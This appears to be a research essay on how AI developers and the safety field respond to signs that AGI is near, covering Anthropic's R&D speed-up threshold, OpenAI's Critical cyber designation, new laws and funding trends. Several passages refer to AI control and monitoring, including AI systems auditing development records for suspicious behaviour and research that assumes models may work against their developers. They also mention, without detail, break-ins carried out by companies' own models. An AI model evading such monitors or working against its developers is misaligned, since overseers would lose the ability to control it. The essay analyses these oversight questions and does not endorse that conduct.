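The later wording is more exact. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of a factor of 81. But the company still has to judge what the pace would have been without AI.

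People with access to the same private data found the threshold hard to apply. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in the public version of its August report, but added in the private version that it had plausibly exceeded that. METR also thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz reports that by November, Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed it.

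On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true, but they show a weakness in the design. Companies train and release models one at a time, so when a trend crosses a threshold, there may be no particular model to hold back.

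Test scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that acts on a forecast can respond earlier. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because the company had removed them from METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website. The company may have disclosed it to investors first because misleading them in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

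Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan at this level includes:

- ambitious research into computer security
- complete records of its AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic checks of its models' alignment
- risk reports that an outside expert reviews

Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry than it says it can commit to alone. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse one.

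On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve its security and alignment work, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic probably did not have the clear lead that would have obliged it to wait. The delay therefore looks voluntary, which supports the company's claim that it can still act cautiously under the looser policy. But it also means Anthropic decided for itself how long to wait and what would count as ready.

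### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades how dangerous a model's abilities are in several areas, including cyberattacks. Under the 2023 version, which Karnofsky quotes, OpenAI would stop developing a model if it scored "critical" even with safeguards taken into account. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, and to halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve. A model would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

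On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with ordinary paying customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

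The framework changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company wrote the threshold down in advance, told the public when a model came near it, treated doubt as a reason for caution, and withheld the most dangerous abilities from most users. But readers of the 2023 version who expected Critical to mean a halt would have been surprised by a release two days after the designation. The 2025 version permits such a release if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI decides whether they are.

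OpenAI was also changing its rules while it applied them. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that a revision was coming, which could make the rules stricter or looser. Competition could also weaken the rules, because the 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

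### What the law requires

Anthropic counts it as a success that its policy and similar ones helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws make some company promises enforceable.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
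| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes to pose systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or order it to restrict or withdraw the model |

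Most of these duties apply once a model's training uses more than a set amount of computing power, and the leading companies' models passed that point some time ago. None of the three laws requires a company to stop when its model reaches a particular dangerous ability. California's law leaves each company to define such thresholds in its own framework and requires it to follow what it publishes. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise, but the company can still weaken one as its model approaches a threshold. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not by itself break the California law.

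European rules come closest to an if-then commitment with an outside enforcer. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, decide which they will accept, and agree to continue with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The company judges the risks first, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to challenge its judgement.

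Amodei wants American law to go further. Mathur reports that Amodei's November proposal would require companies to assess the risks of a new leading model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. The power to block internal use matters most for automated AI research, because a model can help build its successors even if the company never releases it.

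## Whether safety and policy work moves efficiently after new evidence

If-then commitments bind only the companies that build AI. Most people who might respond to a sign that AGI is near have made no such commitments. They are researchers choosing their next project, funders choosing grants, and officials choosing what to prepare for. They respond efficiently if they shift effort in proportion to the evidence, direct it to the problems the evidence bears on, and start early enough to finish.

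A response can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A funder who doubled every safety grant after the Hugging Face break-in would have reacted strongly, but without focusing on companies' control of their own agents. Another who set up a five-year doctoral programme on controlling agents would have picked the right problem, but the students might graduate after AGI arrives.

### How far effort should move

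A simple model gives "in proportion" an exact meaning. Suppose a foundation divides its budget between work that matters only if AGI arrives within three years and work that matters only if it arrives later. Both kinds are equally valuable in their own futures, and each doubling of spending on either adds the same benefit. If *p* is the probability that AGI is near and *x* is the share of the budget for that case, the expected benefit depends on

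p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

which is greatest when *x* equals *p*. The foundation should spend 20% on the near case if it gives that case a 20% chance, and 50% if a sign raises the chance to 50%. Real problems differ in importance and in how fast returns diminish, so the rule is only a rough guide. But it counts against ignoring a 20% chance, and also against betting everything on a 50% one.

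Conservation of expected evidence implies that the foundation's probability and its division of effort should, on average, stay the same. Someone who says "I do no work for short timelines now, but I expect the evidence will soon push me towards it" already has a reason to do some. In the model, the foundation can't save its money until it knows more, but in practice some projects can wait.

### Why long projects must start before the sign

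Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive in exactly three years, and that otherwise it is decades away. A sign will appear 18 months before AGI arrives, but it will also appear as a false alarm in a quarter of the futures where AGI is decades away. Out of 100 futures, the sign appears in 40, and AGI follows 18 months later in 20 of those.

A six-month project that starts when the sign appears would still finish a year before AGI, but a 24-month project would finish six months too late. The longer project has to start within the next year, before anyone knows whether the sign will come.

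| Plan | Total cost over 100 futures, in whole projects | Futures in which the work is ready for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month project, start now | 100 | 20 |
| Six-month project, wait for the sign | 40 | 20 |
| 24-month project, start now | 100 | 20 |
| 24-month project, wait for the sign | 40 | 0 |
| 24-month project, do six months now and the rest only after a sign | 55 | 20 |

Waiting cuts the cost of the short project by 60% and loses nothing, but it makes the long project useless. The plan in the last row does a quarter of the long project in all 100 futures and the rest in only 40, which costs 25 + 30 = 55. Starting the long project outright is worthwhile only if success is worth more than five times the project's full cost, but doing it in stages lowers that threshold to 2.75 times.

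Anyone who would start a long project after a sign that AGI is near should do the first part now, even though that work will probably be wasted. The first part need not be research. It could be hiring two people who understand the problem or negotiating access to a company's data, either of which may take six months.

Delays in confirming a warning also leave people less time to act on it. METR found that Anthropic's pace had increased from October 2025, but published this finding 13 months later. If the increase had been the start of an 18-month warning period, a funder who waited for METR's confirmation would have had five months left.

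### Ord on early and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described the general trade-off. The main reason to delay work is what he called nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may find that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

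- Course setting, which means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction. A correction helps more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation less likely to collapse.
- Growth, such as recruiting people who go on to recruit others.
- Serial depth, when each stage of a project has to wait for the one before, as with the floors of a skyscraper.

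Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much in 2014 as it would be later. He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of needed at most a couple of years' head start. He also allowed for some early research on specific risks, mainly to find out whether they were real and to give the subject academic credibility.

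His advice depended on the dates he was using. Surveys at the time gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, 25 to 35 years away. He guessed that an hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. At a growth rate of 20% a year, one hour becomes about 95 after 25 years, but only 1.7 after three. A convincing sign that AGI is near should therefore move people from recruiting and training to direct work, as well as from one problem to another. They can consistently plan for this change in advance because it follows from having less time left, not from evidence they are ignoring.

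One training programme shows how early funding can help. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. A funder who waited for ChatGPT before supporting such a programme would have started three years later.

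### Which questions can wait for AI to help

*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) makes a newer case for delaying some work on AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and others should do about advanced AI. AI systems may soon do much of this research, and the post supposes that the world's capacity for it will be a hundred times greater in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. It argues that work done today on a question that can safely wait until then would add very little, so people should concentrate on decisions that somebody has to make sooner.

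| Topic | Postpone | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living with superintelligent agents | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
| Alignment | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world like today's | Dangers from misaligned systems before superintelligence |
| Seizures of power | Coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Concentration of power in the next few years |
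| AI welfare | How companies should respond to each kind of self-report from a model | Which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

The post recommends postponing questions about later-stage topics unless there is a definite reason to think they can't wait. It still advises a brief first look at postponed questions, in case postponing them is a mistake.

A commenter objected that nobody can be sure the extra labour will arrive in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it does none. Work on that question today keeps about half its value:

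0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.51

If the chance of AI help with a question is 90%, working on it now keeps about 11% of its value. Topics often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a 50% chance of help is a reason to do less work on a question, but rarely a reason to drop it. A defender of the post accepted the arithmetic but thought people could be more than 90% confident of help on some questions. The commenter thought such confidence would seldom be justified, because AI might become good at engineering well before philosophy, the people who need help might lack access to the best systems, or they might need the answer earlier than they expect.

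The commenter has the stronger argument. Access is already a problem, since in October 2026 Anthropic's staff were working with models that nobody outside could use. But the post is right that a sign of faster AI research should affect which questions people choose to work on. After METR's report, for example, a detailed plan for governing distant galaxies is worth even less of a human researcher's time.

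MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), agree that people should leave some work to AI, such as the search for new drugs. But AI may not do much to speed up other preparations, because treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and officials need time to learn a subject. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power it brings to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. Work on such a treaty therefore has to start before there is a clear sign that AGI is near.

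### Muehlhauser's question

Whether leaders will act well once they can see the signs is an old question. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* By elites he meant the people who run governments and companies. He set out an argument for hope, whose basic structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman:

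1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, because performance in most areas of AI improves fairly smoothly.
2. If elites see signals, they will probably take safety measures. They paid for a response to the risk from asteroids, and AI threatens them personally in a way that climate change may not.
3. If they take safety measures, those measures will probably be good enough, partly because early AI systems can help.

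Muehlhauser did not find this very comforting. He replied that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was more than a 10% chance of no visible signals, and that the measures would probably be insufficient. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, he answered the question with "probably not".

Thirteen years later there have been plenty of signals, although a sudden final jump could still come too quickly for them to give warning. Their appearance strengthens the argument for hope only slightly. Someone who gave its three steps chances of 90%, 60% and 50% would have put the overall chance of success at 27%. Learning that signals did appear, which is the first step, raises this to 30%. Nearly all of the remaining doubt is about what people do with the signals, which can be partly measured.

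### How much the field has grown

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff by September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. This rough count misses many people who do safety research in universities, companies and Chinese institutes. A member of one research centre also said the centre had about 18 technical safety researchers, rather than the ten given in the analysis.

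The yearly paper counts below come from a project that had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The last row gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly grant totals, as listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The fund makes most of its grants to reduce extreme risks from AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
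|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999, without NeurIPS |
| Share of all accepted papers | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | no figure | $33 million | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |

The share of papers rose most in 2024, about when work begun after ChatGPT's release would have appeared. ChatGPT may have contributed, but language models also became the main subject of machine learning in those years, and companies wanted products that did not misbehave. Much of the growth came from researchers with no link to the established safety organisations and funders. These researchers may have been responding more to the market than to the danger.

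A projection that extends the trend up to 2022 is a better guide to how later events affected staff numbers. It predicted 484 technical safety staff in 2025, while the actual estimate was 620, or 28% more. Some of the difference may come from finding organisations that the earlier count had missed. This suggests that the field was already growing quickly before ChatGPT, and that the events of the next three years together made it somewhat larger than it would otherwise have been.

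Funding has grown much faster, mostly in the past year. The 13 funders in Manifund's table gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though the table counts some money twice and has no 2025 figure for two of them. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has set aside for catastrophic risks generally. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses language models to check its claims, lists only $46 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2023, but that figure probably covers a narrower range of work.

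Very little of this increase can be a response to the break-in or to METR's report. Manifund last updated its table four days before METR published. The running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had already risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, according to an earlier copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped taking applications for its main 2026 round in April. That round was larger mainly because it had a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who gave $29 million. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for earlier rounds, gave $34 million, about the fund's total for the year before.

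AI progress can also increase funding without changing anyone's mind about the danger. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth grows as the company's value rises. In June the foundation said it was finalising safety grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

Government spending is harder to track because there seems to be no public yearly total. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but that includes money from companies and charities, and the published figure is not broken down by funder.

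### Where the new effort went

The share of staff doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from about a quarter in 2022 to about 45% in 2025, while the field nearly tripled in size. Recruitment alone could account for this shift, since about 400 of the roughly 700 people added went into non-technical work. A field growing this fast can change direction even if experienced researchers are slow to leave their specialities.

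Technical work moved towards testing models. In 2025 METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, all founded in 2023, employed about 100 of the 620 technical staff. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) reports that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety research in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. This shift was a sensible response to how little outsiders knew about coming models. The UK institute, which came out of the 2023 policy response, is the clearest case of an event leading to new work. METR is a less clear case because it grew out of a project already under way.

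Much less effort had gone into the problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. AI control is research on preventing harm from AI systems even if they are working against their developers. In the 2025 count, organisations devoted mainly to control had 11 staff. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Nine were about control, 53 about monitoring AI systems and 45 about safety when several AI systems interact, together less than 5% of the total. Conference papers understate work on control, since much of it appears in reports and blog posts, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

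These figures describe the field before the break-in, so they show how well it had prepared but not how it responded. Funding for control has since increased a lot. In September 2026 Coefficient reported a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which specialises in control, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The Redwood grant addresses the problem that the break-in exposed, but Coefficient may have decided on it before the break-in, and Redwood was already a leading organisation in the field.

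To separate these explanations, somebody would have to ask researchers and funders soon after an event what they had started and dropped, and why. Yearly totals don't show this, or how many people changed topic within the same organisation, which is probably the quickest way to respond.

### What slows people down

Funders can announce new money faster than they can spend it well. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants, so each would have to handle tens of millions of dollars at this year's level of giving. He had seen promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so its staff could look for projects themselves.

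Funding decisions take time even when there are enough staff. Coefficient promises applicants to some of its programmes an answer within three months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took five months from closing its main 2026 round to publishing its recommendations, and the head of the company that runs the process admitted to delays and confusion. If a project waits five months for a decision and then needs four months to recruit, an 18-month warning leaves nine months for the work.

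Some funders are trying to speed up grant-making. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people make faster grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Lightcone Commons, a grant-making platform announced in July 2026, is meant to reach decisions in two to three weeks by early 2027.

Training is harder to speed up. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, which suggests that the field lacks places and supervisors more than it lacks interested people. New supervisors have to be researchers who already know the subject, so a funder can't add many in the months after a sign that AGI is near. Ord's case for early investment is strongest here, even for someone who thinks AGI is only a few years away.

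Lack of access to models limits what outsiders can do, however much money they have. A university group can't study how 1,200 of a company's most capable agents behave together unless the company lets it, and even METR needed Anthropic's permission. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Companies can restrict access when outsiders most need it, as Anthropic did when it stopped outside cyber evaluations after its own models' break-ins.
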